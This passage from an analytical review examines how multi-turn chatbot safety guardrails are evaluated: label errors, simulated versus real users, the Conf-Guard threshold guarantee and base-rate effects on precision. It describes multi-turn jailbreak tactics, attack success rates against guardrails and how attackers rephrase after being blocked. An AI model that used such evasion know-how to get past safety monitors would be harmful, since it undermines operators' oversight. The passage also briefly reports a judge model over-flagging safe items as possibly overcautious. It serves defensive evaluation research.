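The onset labels are also less certain than the judge's kappa of 0.95 suggests. The human annotators labelled whole conversations, so their agreement doesn't show that the judge found the right turn. The judge also had to ignore any harm other than the one the conversation was designed to bring out, whereas CompanionGuard has to look for all 13 categories. A companion might insult the user at turn 2 and become manipulative at turn 4. If the target was manipulation, the judge would label the first three turns safe, including the one with the insult.

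Claude Sonnet 5's results suggest that this happens fairly often. It was the judge that supplied the labels, and Liao and colleagues also tested it as a guardrail with the full policy. Its accuracy was only 72%, and its scores imply that it flagged about 44% of the examples labelled safe. It may be overcautious in that role, but some of those flags were probably correct.

### What wrong labels do to a score

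Suppose a test has 1,000 items labelled unsafe, but 100 of them are actually safe. A perfect guardrail flags only the other 900, so its measured recall is 90%, while a guardrail that flags everything gets 100%. If the test also has 1,000 correctly labelled safe items, the perfect guardrail's F1 is 0.95, and a developer could not tell from that score that the guardrail had made no mistakes.

More generally, let e be the share of unsafe labels that are wrong, r the guardrail's true recall, and f the rate at which it flags the mislabelled items. Then

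measured recall = (1 − e) × r + e × f.

Wrong labels can reverse a ranking. Suppose 10% of the conversations labelled unsafe are actually safe (e = 0.10). A guardrail that flags 90% of the truly unsafe conversations (r = 0.90) and 2% of the mislabelled ones (f = 0.02) has a measured recall of 81.2%. A guardrail that flags 88% of the truly unsafe conversations (r = 0.88) and 30% of the mislabelled ones (f = 0.30) has a measured recall of 82.2%, so it ranks higher even though it catches less harm and raises more false alarms on the mislabelled conversations.

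MTAG-Bench shows how large the effect can be. Subramanian and colleagues count all 182 conversations as unsafe when they score their own detector, MTAG-Probe, and they report a recall of 78.6%, or 143 conversations. But neither annotator found 48 of the 182 unsafe. If the annotators are right about those 48, a perfect detector would flag only the other 134 and score 73.6%, less than MTAG-Probe. MTAG-Probe must have flagged at least nine conversations that neither annotator found unsafe. It was trained on labels from the same process, so it may have learned some of the judges' mistakes.

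Errors among the safe labels matter most when the false positive rate has to be very low. If ten of 1,000 items labeled safe are actually unsafe, a perfect guardrail will flag those ten and appear to have a false positive rate of 1%. An operator who needs a rate of 0.05% per turn, as in the earlier calculation for 20-turn conversations, couldn't use that test to check whether a guardrail meets it.

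*Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* proposes measuring the damage from wrong training labels by changing a share η of the labels at random and recording how quickly F1 falls, as the slope −dF1/dη. Random errors probably do less harm than errors concentrated on one kind of item, such as careful answers to disguised requests, because a guardrail can learn concentrated errors as if they were a rule.

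### When people disagree about a reply

Some conversations have no clearly correct label. In the former colleague example, the assistant might say that it doesn't know where she lives, but that the second street sounds more likely. Two annotators who have both read the policy carefully could disagree about this reply. One might call it unsafe because it encourages the user to act on a guess about where she lives, while the other might call it safe because it discloses nothing.

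Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) built the *DICES Dataset* to study how people differ in judging the safety of chatbot conversations. They collected many safety ratings for each conversation, along with demographic information about the raters, and kept the spread of votes. Researchers can therefore examine whether groups of raters differ and how the method of combining votes affects the final label, neither of which a single majority label would show.

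A small panel can make a contested label look more settled than it is. Suppose 60% of all potential raters would call a reply unsafe. The chance that at least two of three random raters do so is

0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 ≈ 0.65,

so about a third of such panels would label the same reply safe. If 90% of raters would call it unsafe, the panel would agree with them 97% of the time. A guardrail's apparent errors on the first kind of reply are partly luck.

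Some newer datasets use more than two labels to handle borderline cases. *DT-Guard* (2026) labels 44,763 items, or 5.5% of its data, as "borderline". *SafeAtlas-VL* uses five levels of risk. Because people find it hard to assign an exact level, its annotators compared two items at a time and said which was riskier, or that they were equal. Their answers supported the overall order of the levels, and most of the remaining ambiguity was between neighbouring ones. If a test separated safe from unsafe between two neighbouring levels, much of that ambiguity would appear as guardrail errors.

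A separate label for borderline items is useful only if the builder also decides how to score them. Dropping them makes a test look cleaner, but it removes replies that a guardrail will have to judge in use. It is better to report recall and false positives on the items where raters largely agree, and to show separately how often the guardrail flags the contested ones. An operator can then choose a guardrail that is as strict or lenient on contested items as the product requires. For example, a companion app for teenagers and a research tool for privacy lawyers might reasonably treat the guess about the second street differently.

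## Do scores on generated dialogues predict performance in real use?

Even with perfect labels, a score describes a guardrail's performance only on the conversations in the test. Generated dialogues can differ from real use in how users write and behave, how the assistant replies, and how common unsafe conversations are. Differences in users and replies can change a guardrail's recall and false positive rate. A different share of unsafe conversations changes the proportion of its flags that are correct, even if recall and the false positive rate stay the same.

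### How simulated users differ from real ones

In *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026), Liu, Yun and colleagues took 1,000 real conversations from WildChat and a similar collection, each with at least four user turns on a single task. They summarised each task and had seven simulated users attempt it, with GPT-4o-mini as the assistant. They told a "generic" simulated user to act as "a human user" and gave a "detailed" one a persona that fitted the task. The table shows averages for five of the seven simulated users.

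| User | Turns | User's words per conversation | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 7.0 | 150 | 9.2 |
| UserLM, a model trained to write like users | 7.4 | 90 | 10.8 |
| Gemma 3, generic | 4.3 | 309 | 2.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini, generic | 7.0 | 418 | 2.1 |
| GPT-5.2, generic | 5.0 | 659 | 9.9 |
| GPT-5.2, detailed | 7.0 | 2,102 | 6.5 |

The general-purpose models wrote two to 14 times as much as real people. Most also made fewer errors. An automatic grammar checker measured the error rate, so GPT-5.2's high figure may not reflect human-like mistakes. Simulated users also revealed more about themselves, praised the assistant more and expressed joy more often. Liu and colleagues conclude that simulated users are easier to talk to than real people, which could make a chatbot look better than it is.

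The gap in length depends on the simulator and the setting. In the customer service data used in *Screen Before You Serve*, the user's side of a conversation had a median of 19 words in production and 111 in simulation. The median number of user turns was three in real conversations and six in simulated ones. Almost a quarter of real conversations had only one user turn, while a quarter of simulated ones reached the simulator's limit of eight.

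*Lost in Simulation* (2026) found that simulated users and people took similar numbers of turns and wrote similar numbers of words per turn. But simulated users wrote something polite, such as "please" or an apology, in 39.2% of their turns, compared with 19.9% for people, and asked questions in 18.8%, compared with 9.8%. Telling the simulator to be less polite closed some of the gaps. *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (2025), which put people and simulated users in almost identical settings, also found some consistent behaviour and some significant differences.

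A builder can correct length with a word limit, but other habits are harder to remove. *TRACER* (2026) analyses why evaluators recognised simulated users as non-human. With simulators based on Gemini and Doubao models, the lack of typos, fillers and unfinished sentences was a reason in 94% to 99% of cases. Real customers were terse and gave information bit by bit. A smaller model trained to imitate these habits came closer to real users.

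Such differences can change a test's result. According to *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026), customer service agents completed 63.6% of tasks with real people and up to 77.8% with simulated ones. The simulated customers volunteered all the relevant facts, put up with the agent's mistakes and never showed real frustration. These figures measure the agents' competence, but a guardrail's false alarms could also depend on how simulated users behave. In the former colleague example, a real user at turn 4 might type only "which one then". A simulated user would probably thank the assistant, mention the farewell card again and name both streets, giving the guardrail far more context.

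Judge models are a poor check on realism. In *ToolTurns* (2026), a judge gave simulated users an average quality score of 0.851 and the reference dialogues 0.772, partly because the simulated conversations were longer and had more follow-up questions. A builder who used such scores to choose a simulator could pick one that is less like a real user.

These studies contain little evidence about how often users change the subject or how long they keep trying. Liu and colleagues deliberately chose single-task conversations, so their data can't show whether simulated users move between subjects as people do. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap* reports that simulated customers switched strategy more often than real ones, which is only indirect evidence about persistence.

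None of the studies compares simulated attackers with real ones, either. Prompt logs recovered by Cisco's security researchers provide some evidence about real attackers. Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this* (August 2026) reports that real misuse was mostly plainly worded. A test made up entirely of elaborate attacks would therefore not be representative of actual misuse, at least the kind that leaves such logs.

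### The same requests, different assistants

The assistant also affects how much unsafe material reaches a guardrail. In *CoSafe*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2024) sent the same 1,400 multi-turn attacks to five open models. An automatic classifier rated 53.5% of Alpaca's replies harmful, compared with 11% of Llama 3's. A guardrail checking Alpaca's replies would therefore have almost five times as many harmful ones to catch as a guardrail checking Llama 3's.

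The effect of the dialogue format varied between models. When Yu and colleagues turned single prompts into dialogues, the share of harmful replies rose from 14.5% to 39.4% for Llama 2 but fell from 34.9% to 11% for Llama 3. They suggest that the extra context sometimes helped a model recognise what the user wanted. A builder who collected replies from only one of these models would be misled about the other.

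Zhang and colleagues generated each of their datasets twice, once with an assistant that behaved normally and once with an assistant that had to comply on the last turn of an attack. They consider the normal replies more realistic and use the compliant assistant to isolate the guardrail's effect.

The attack success rate depends heavily on which assistant is used in the test. In one set of human-written attacks, at a threshold where the guardrail stopped none of the malicious requests in time, 51% succeeded against the normal assistant and all succeeded against the compliant one. An operator with a well-behaved assistant could therefore report that about half of the attacks failed, even though the guardrail stopped none of them in time.

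### A transfer test on 972 conversations

Mishra and colleagues directly tested whether a detector trained on generated dialogues works on other material. They trained CRA-Net only on conversations from CRA-Bench, then tested it on the 972 conversations mentioned earlier: 750 unsafe ones from CoSafe and 222 harmless ones from ShareGPT.

CRA-Net reached an AUROC of 0.919, below Qwen3Guard (0.997) but above Llama Guard 3 (0.695), which had scored about 1.0 on CRA-Bench. Mishra and colleagues conclude that the features CRA-Net learned from generated data also work on "human-authored" attacks, and that testing on generated data alone would have missed Llama Guard's weakness.

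The CoSafe paper contradicts the description of the attacks as human-authored. Yu and colleagues took 100 harmful prompts from each of 14 categories in an existing dataset and had GPT-4 expand them into dialogues. People revised only the dialogues that GPT-4's safety training had interfered with. The unsafe half of the transfer test is therefore mostly machine-written, and CRA-Net's result on it measures transfer from one kind of generated attack to another.

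CoSafe's attacks are also a poor match for the gradual escalation that Mishra and colleagues wanted to test. Each dialogue ends with a harmful question that refers to an earlier turn, using a phrase like "a person with this condition" instead of naming the condition. A guardrail has to identify what the phrase refers to, but the harm doesn't necessarily build up over the conversation.

The harmless half of the dialogues comes from real users, while GPT-4 wrote most of the unsafe half, so a classifier could tell them apart by who wrote them instead of by whether they are safe. Mishra and colleagues also removed ShareGPT conversations that contained certain unsafe keywords, which makes the two groups easier to tell apart by subject. CRA-Net doesn't receive the text, but it could still benefit from a difference in reply length between the groups.

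Llama Guard's low score is also hard to interpret. Mishra and colleagues labelled conversations unsafe based on which part of the collection they came from, without checking the replies. Yu and colleagues found that most models gave harmless answers to the majority of these questions. If many of the 750 conversations end with a safe reply, Llama Guard's low risk scores for them may be correct.

CRA-Net's threshold transferred much less well than its ranking. Mishra and colleagues set the threshold to catch 90% of unsafe conversations in CRA-Bench, but on the transfer set it caught only 155 of 750 (20.7%) and wrongly flagged 1.8% of the harmless conversations. To catch 90% of the CoSafe attacks, CRA-Net would have to flag 16.2% of the harmless conversations.

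A threshold chosen on generated data can also be too strict for real conversations. In another experiment, Mishra and colleagues trained CRA-Net on all five threat families and again chose a threshold for 90% recall on generated data. At that threshold, CRA-Net flagged 80% of 1,000 ShareGPT conversations. A variant of CRA-Net flagged all 1,000 at 0.476, the threshold chosen for it on generated data, but none at 0.492.

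The published results don't show how many false alarms Qwen3Guard would raise. They list a false positive rate of 100% at 90% recall, which is impossible with an AUROC of 0.997. If that rate were correct, at least a tenth of the unsafe conversations would score no higher than the lowest-scoring safe one, so AUROC could be at most 0.95.

### Conf-Guard's guarantee and its condition

Conf-Guard, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in November 2026, chooses a threshold for an existing guardrail's risk score. The threshold provably stops a given share of attacks, as long as future attacks resemble the ones used to set it.

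In Conf-Guard, a low score means high risk. After each reply, the guardrail computes a score s from the conversation so far, and Conf-Guard compares it with a threshold λ. Let t₁ be the first turn with s ≤ λ. Conf-Guard withholds that turn's reply and ends the conversation, so the last turn shown to the user is

τ = t₁ − 1.

If no score falls to λ or below, the conversation runs to its end. Conf-Guard has stopped an attack in time if τ ≤ τ*, where τ* is the last acceptable turn, as defined earlier. To choose λ, the operator needs n malicious conversations with known values of τ*, and a target γ, the share of attacks to stop. The calibration is equivalent to these steps:

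1. For each conversation i, find the lowest threshold cᵢ that would have stopped it in time.
2. Sort these n values from lowest to highest.
3. Set λ to the k-th value, where k is (n + 1) × γ, rounded up.

With 99 conversations and a target of 90%, k is 90, so the chosen threshold stops at least 90 of the 99 in time. For a new malicious conversation, the guarantee is

P(τ ≤ τ*) ≥ γ.

If nothing about how the new conversation arose sets it apart from the other 99, its own value c is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order. It therefore has at least a 90% chance of being among the first 90. This holds regardless of how good the guardrail is or how attacks are distributed.

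The guarantee has limits even when its condition holds. It covers only malicious conversations, so a rule that ends every conversation before the first reply satisfies it. A guardrail with uninformative scores will meet the target by halting many harmless conversations. With a target of 90%, an operator needs at least nine calibration conversations, because with fewer, k is larger than n and Conf-Guard has to halt every conversation. The 90% is an average over possible calibration sets, so the result from any one set will vary. With 99 calibration conversations, the share of attacks that a particular threshold stops would typically differ from 90% by about three percentage points.

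The guarantee assumes that the calibration conversations and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that their joint probability distribution is the same in any order. If the new conversation were shuffled in with the others, no systematic difference would identify it. The turns within a conversation don't have to be exchangeable, so an attacker may change tactics partway through. Zhang and colleagues suggest hiring testers picked at random from a pool. The guarantee would then apply to further attacks by testers picked in the same way.

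Exchangeability defines exactly how realistic the generated conversations must be. The whole set must have the same mix of aims, tactics, writing styles and assistant replies as future attacks, so it can fall short even if each conversation looks plausible. If language models play the attackers during calibration but people attack the product, the simulated users' verbosity and politeness are enough to break this condition.

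The condition is stricter than necessary, because the guarantee can still hold if the differences don't affect c. Extra politeness, for example, doesn't break the guarantee if it leaves the guardrail's scores unchanged. But an operator needs some real attacks to check whether the scores are unaffected.

A shift in tactics shows how the guarantee can fail. Imagine that Conf-Guard stops 90% of familiar attacks but only half of a new kind, which makes up a fifth of future attacks. The overall share it stops is

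0.8 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 0.50 = 0.82.

Zhang and colleagues tried a version of this by calibrating on ten attack strategies and testing on three others. The guarantee held in most but not all cases. Because the same simulator generated all the attacks, the experiment doesn't test the larger change from simulated attackers to people. Attackers who learn from being blocked, like those Shen and colleagues used against TurnGate, would also violate the condition.

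### Simulated and human conversations side by side

Zhang and colleagues' benchmark allows a rare comparison between simulated and human conversations because it contains both. In two of its three sources, language models from Google or OpenAI wrote all the dialogue. The simulated attackers each followed one of 13 strategies, while the harmless users asked clear, concise questions about subjects such as travel or sport. The third source, described earlier, combines human-written attacks with harmless WildChat conversations.

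The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded against the compliant assistant, so lower is better. Zhang and colleagues set the threshold for each guardrail and source so that the guardrail halted 5% of harmless conversations.

| Guardrail | Simulated (OpenAI) | Simulated (Google) | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 3.8% | 13.0% | 62.9% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 9.6% | 21.2% | 56.2% |
| HarmBench classifier | 17.8% | 19.7% | 87.6% |
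| Llama Guard 3, without history | 28.4% | 47.6% | 68.5% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety | 53.8% | 51.0% | 68.5% |
| Llama Guard 3, with history | 59.1% | 73.1% | 69.7% |
| Best version of Conf-Guard | 3.4% | 12.5% | 47.2% |

Every guardrail except Llama Guard with history did worse on the human set than on either simulated set, often by a wide margin. WildGuard missed fewer than one in 25 attacks in one simulated set but almost two in three in the human set. A buyer who saw only the simulated results would greatly overestimate how well it detects the attacks in the human set.

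The effect of conversation history on the simulated sets also did not appear on the human set. Giving Llama Guard the earlier turns raised the success of attacks by 26 to 31 percentage points on the simulated sets but made almost no difference on the human set. The pattern was similar with the normal assistant, where history raised attack success from 22.1% to 42.8% and from 22.6% to 60.6% on the simulated sets but lowered it slightly, from 40.7% to 37.2%, on the human set. With fewer than 90 human attacks in each test, differences as small as that last one are weak evidence of a real effect.

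Rankings may not carry over reliably either. For the six rows above Conf-Guard, the rank correlation between the two simulated sets is 0.94. Their correlations with the human set are lower, at 0.58 for OpenAI's models and 0.29 for Google's. The HarmBench classifier accounts for much of the disagreement because it ranks second or third on the simulated sets and last on the human one. With the normal assistant, the correlations with the human set are 0.54 and −0.37, but the correlation between the two simulated sets is also lower, at 0.49. Six guardrail versions are too few to show how well rankings transfer in general.

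GPT-4.1's results suggest that the human set is harder because its harmless conversations cause more false alarms. Zhang and colleagues used GPT-4.1 as a guardrail that returns only a verdict, so its threshold couldn't change between sets. With the compliant assistant, it missed 28.1% of the human attacks but 59.1% and 72.6% of the simulated ones. It wrongly halted none of the 208 harmless conversations in either simulated set, but 13.5% of the WildChat ones.

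The simulated attacks were harder for GPT-4.1 than the human ones, but the simulated harmless users were much easier than real ones. The simulated harmless users may have been too easy for the other guardrails as well. If so, those guardrails would have needed a more lenient threshold to halt only 5% of the messier WildChat conversations, and would have missed more attacks. Some WildChat conversations may not have been harmless, which would justify some of GPT-4.1's halts, but the gap is large.

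The share of attacks an operator can aim to stop with Conf-Guard changes accordingly. With WildGuard's scores and a 5% limit on false alarms, that share was 97% in OpenAI's simulated set and 85.5% in Google's, but only 44.5% in the human set. Conf-Guard's guarantee held in all three sets because Zhang and colleagues calibrated on each one separately. They did not calibrate on simulated attacks and test on human ones, which would have shown how the guarantee holds up for an operator who has only generated data.

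### When unsafe conversations are rare

Even a guardrail whose recall and false positive rate carry over perfectly will be wrong much more often in use than on a balanced test. Let π be the base rate, the share of conversations that are unsafe, r the recall and f the false positive rate. Then

precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f).

Take a guardrail with 90% recall and a 5% false positive rate. On a balanced test, π is 0.5 and precision is 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.025), or about 95%. If one conversation in 1,000 is unsafe, the same guardrail would produce these results on a million conversations:

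| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Safe | 49,950 | 949,050 | 999,000 |
| All | 50,850 | 949,150 | 1,000,000 |

Only 900 of the 50,850 flags are correct, so precision is under 2%. The same guardrail had a precision of about 95% on the balanced test.

The true base rate depends heavily on what counts as unsafe. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged about 6% of user messages in WildChat as toxic. But when Mishra and colleagues searched 200,000 English WildChat conversations for ones that escalated by a moderation tool's standards, they found only 59, or about three in 10,000. This estimate is rough, because the tool probably missed some and WildChat's users aren't typical. At that rate, the guardrail's precision would be about 0.5%.

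If one in 1,000 conversations is unsafe and recall stays at 90%, a guardrail needs a false positive rate of about 0.09% for half of its flags to be correct. Even if it raised no false alarms in testing, a builder would need about 3,300 harmless conversations to be 95% confident that the true rate was below 0.09%. Each of Zhang and colleagues' simulated test sets has only 208.

A guardrail with low precision can still be useful if a flag only sends the conversation to a slower, more accurate check, because examining 50,850 conversations takes much less work than examining a million. If the second check had only the same recall and false positive rate as the first, and made independent errors, about 24% of the conversations flagged by both would be unsafe, and the two together would catch 81% of unsafe conversations. In practice, two guardrails tend to flag the same harmless conversations,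 so the improvement would be smaller. If a flag ends the conversation, however, the operator would cut off roughly 50 harmless users for every harmful one.

### What a stress test can support

Builders of generated dialogues can fairly reply that a stress test doesn't have to resemble average use, because its purpose is to find where a guardrail breaks. A representative sample would contain few of the rare or difficult cases most likely to break it. If attackers will eventually try a tactic, it makes sense to test the guardrail against it first.

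This is a good defence of the tests, but it limits what we can conclude from their scores. If the label is right and a real user and assistant could produce the conversation, a miss shows a weakness in the guardrail, even if the conversation isn't typical. A set of such misses can show which policy rules or tactics the guardrail handles badly. A developer can also run the same set on each new version to check whether an update has made anything worse, and a buyer can compare two guardrails on the kinds of attack in the set.

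A guardrail with 90% recall on generated dialogues may not catch 90% of unsafe conversations in a product. Estimating its recall in the product requires test conversations with the same mix of users, assistants and harms as the product has. Estimating precision and the number of false alarms per day also requires the product's base rate of unsafe conversations.

Builders can reasonably treat a guardrail's stress-test score as a lower bound on its performance in real use only if the test is harder than real use in every respect. GPT-4.1's results did not meet this condition, because the simulated attacks were harder for it than human ones but the simulated harmless conversations were easier. A test like that can overstate how often a guardrail will miss attacks in real use and greatly understate how often it will raise false alarms.

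Passing a stress test is weaker evidence than failing one, because attackers may use tactics that the test's builder didn't think of. But a failure can be unimportant if the conversation is too contrived to ever happen in real use. How much a failure matters depends partly on how often similar conversations occur, which a stress test can't measure.

### A study that would measure predictive value

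An operator could find out how well generated tests predict performance by running many guardrails on real traffic without letting them act on it. Williams and colleagues made a similar comparison for assistants when they checked their forecasts of misbehaviour against ChatGPT traffic. For guardrails, the study could work like this:

1. The researchers choose about 20 guardrails and fix their thresholds. They run them on several competing tests, including replies written to order, live generation, conversations held by people and ordinary single prompts.
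2. From each test, they forecast every guardrail's recall and false positive rate in the product, and record the forecasts before they look at any traffic.
3. All 20 guardrails score the product's conversations for a month. The operator's existing protection stays on, and the new verdicts have no effect.
4. Annotators who don't know the verdicts label a sample that includes extra risky conversations, with the correction described earlier.
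5. The researchers compare the forecasts with the results. They report the average error and the rank correlation for each test, alongside a simple baseline forecast that every guardrail will perform at the average level.

If the single-prompt test predicted performance in the product as well as the dialogues did, the extra work of generating dialogues would be hard to justify for prediction alone. The dialogues might still be useful as a stress test.

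Recall is the hardest quantity to measure, because it depends on unsafe conversations that every guardrail missed. Suppose the 20 guardrails together flag 100,000 of a million conversations, and the annotators estimate from a sample that 950 of these are unsafe. The annotators also read 10,000 of the other 900,000 and find no unsafe ones. At the upper end of a 95% confidence range, there could still be about 270 unsafe conversations among the 900,000. A guardrail that caught 900 unsafe conversations could then have a recall anywhere from 74% to 95%. Reading more of the unflagged conversations with relatively high risk scores would narrow the range, as would following up complaints from users.

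The number of guardrails also affects how precisely a study can estimate the correlation between forecast and result. If the observed correlation were 0.6, the 95% confidence interval would be roughly 0.2 to 0.8 with 20 guardrails, and roughly −0.4 to 0.95 with six, the number in the comparison drawn from Zhang and colleagues' table. Repeating the study on several products would narrow the interval and show whether a test that works for a homework helper also works for a companion app.

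The researchers could separate the three gaps by running the guardrails on four sets of conversations, each of which changes one thing:

| Set | Users | Replies | Share unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Simulated | From the test's own generator or target | Half |
| 2 | Simulated | From the product's assistant | Half |
| 3 | Real | From the product's assistant | Half |
| 4 | Real | From the product's assistant | As in the product |

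A change in recall or the false positive rate between the first two sets would measure the effect of the assistant's replies, and a change between the second and third would measure the effect of the users. For a fair comparison, the researchers would have to match the kinds of harm and the subjects of the harmless conversations across the first three sets. If they also kept the same mix of cases within each class in the fourth set, only precision should change. Using the natural mix would then show how much the choice of subjects matters.

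Silent scoring doesn't measure how attackers react when a guardrail blocks them. In a second stage, the operator could add one of the guardrails to the existing protection for a random half of accounts and compare how many unsafe replies reach users in each half. If the guardrail had 80% recall in silent scoring but reduced unsafe replies by only 40%, much of the difference could come from people who rephrased their requests and tried again.
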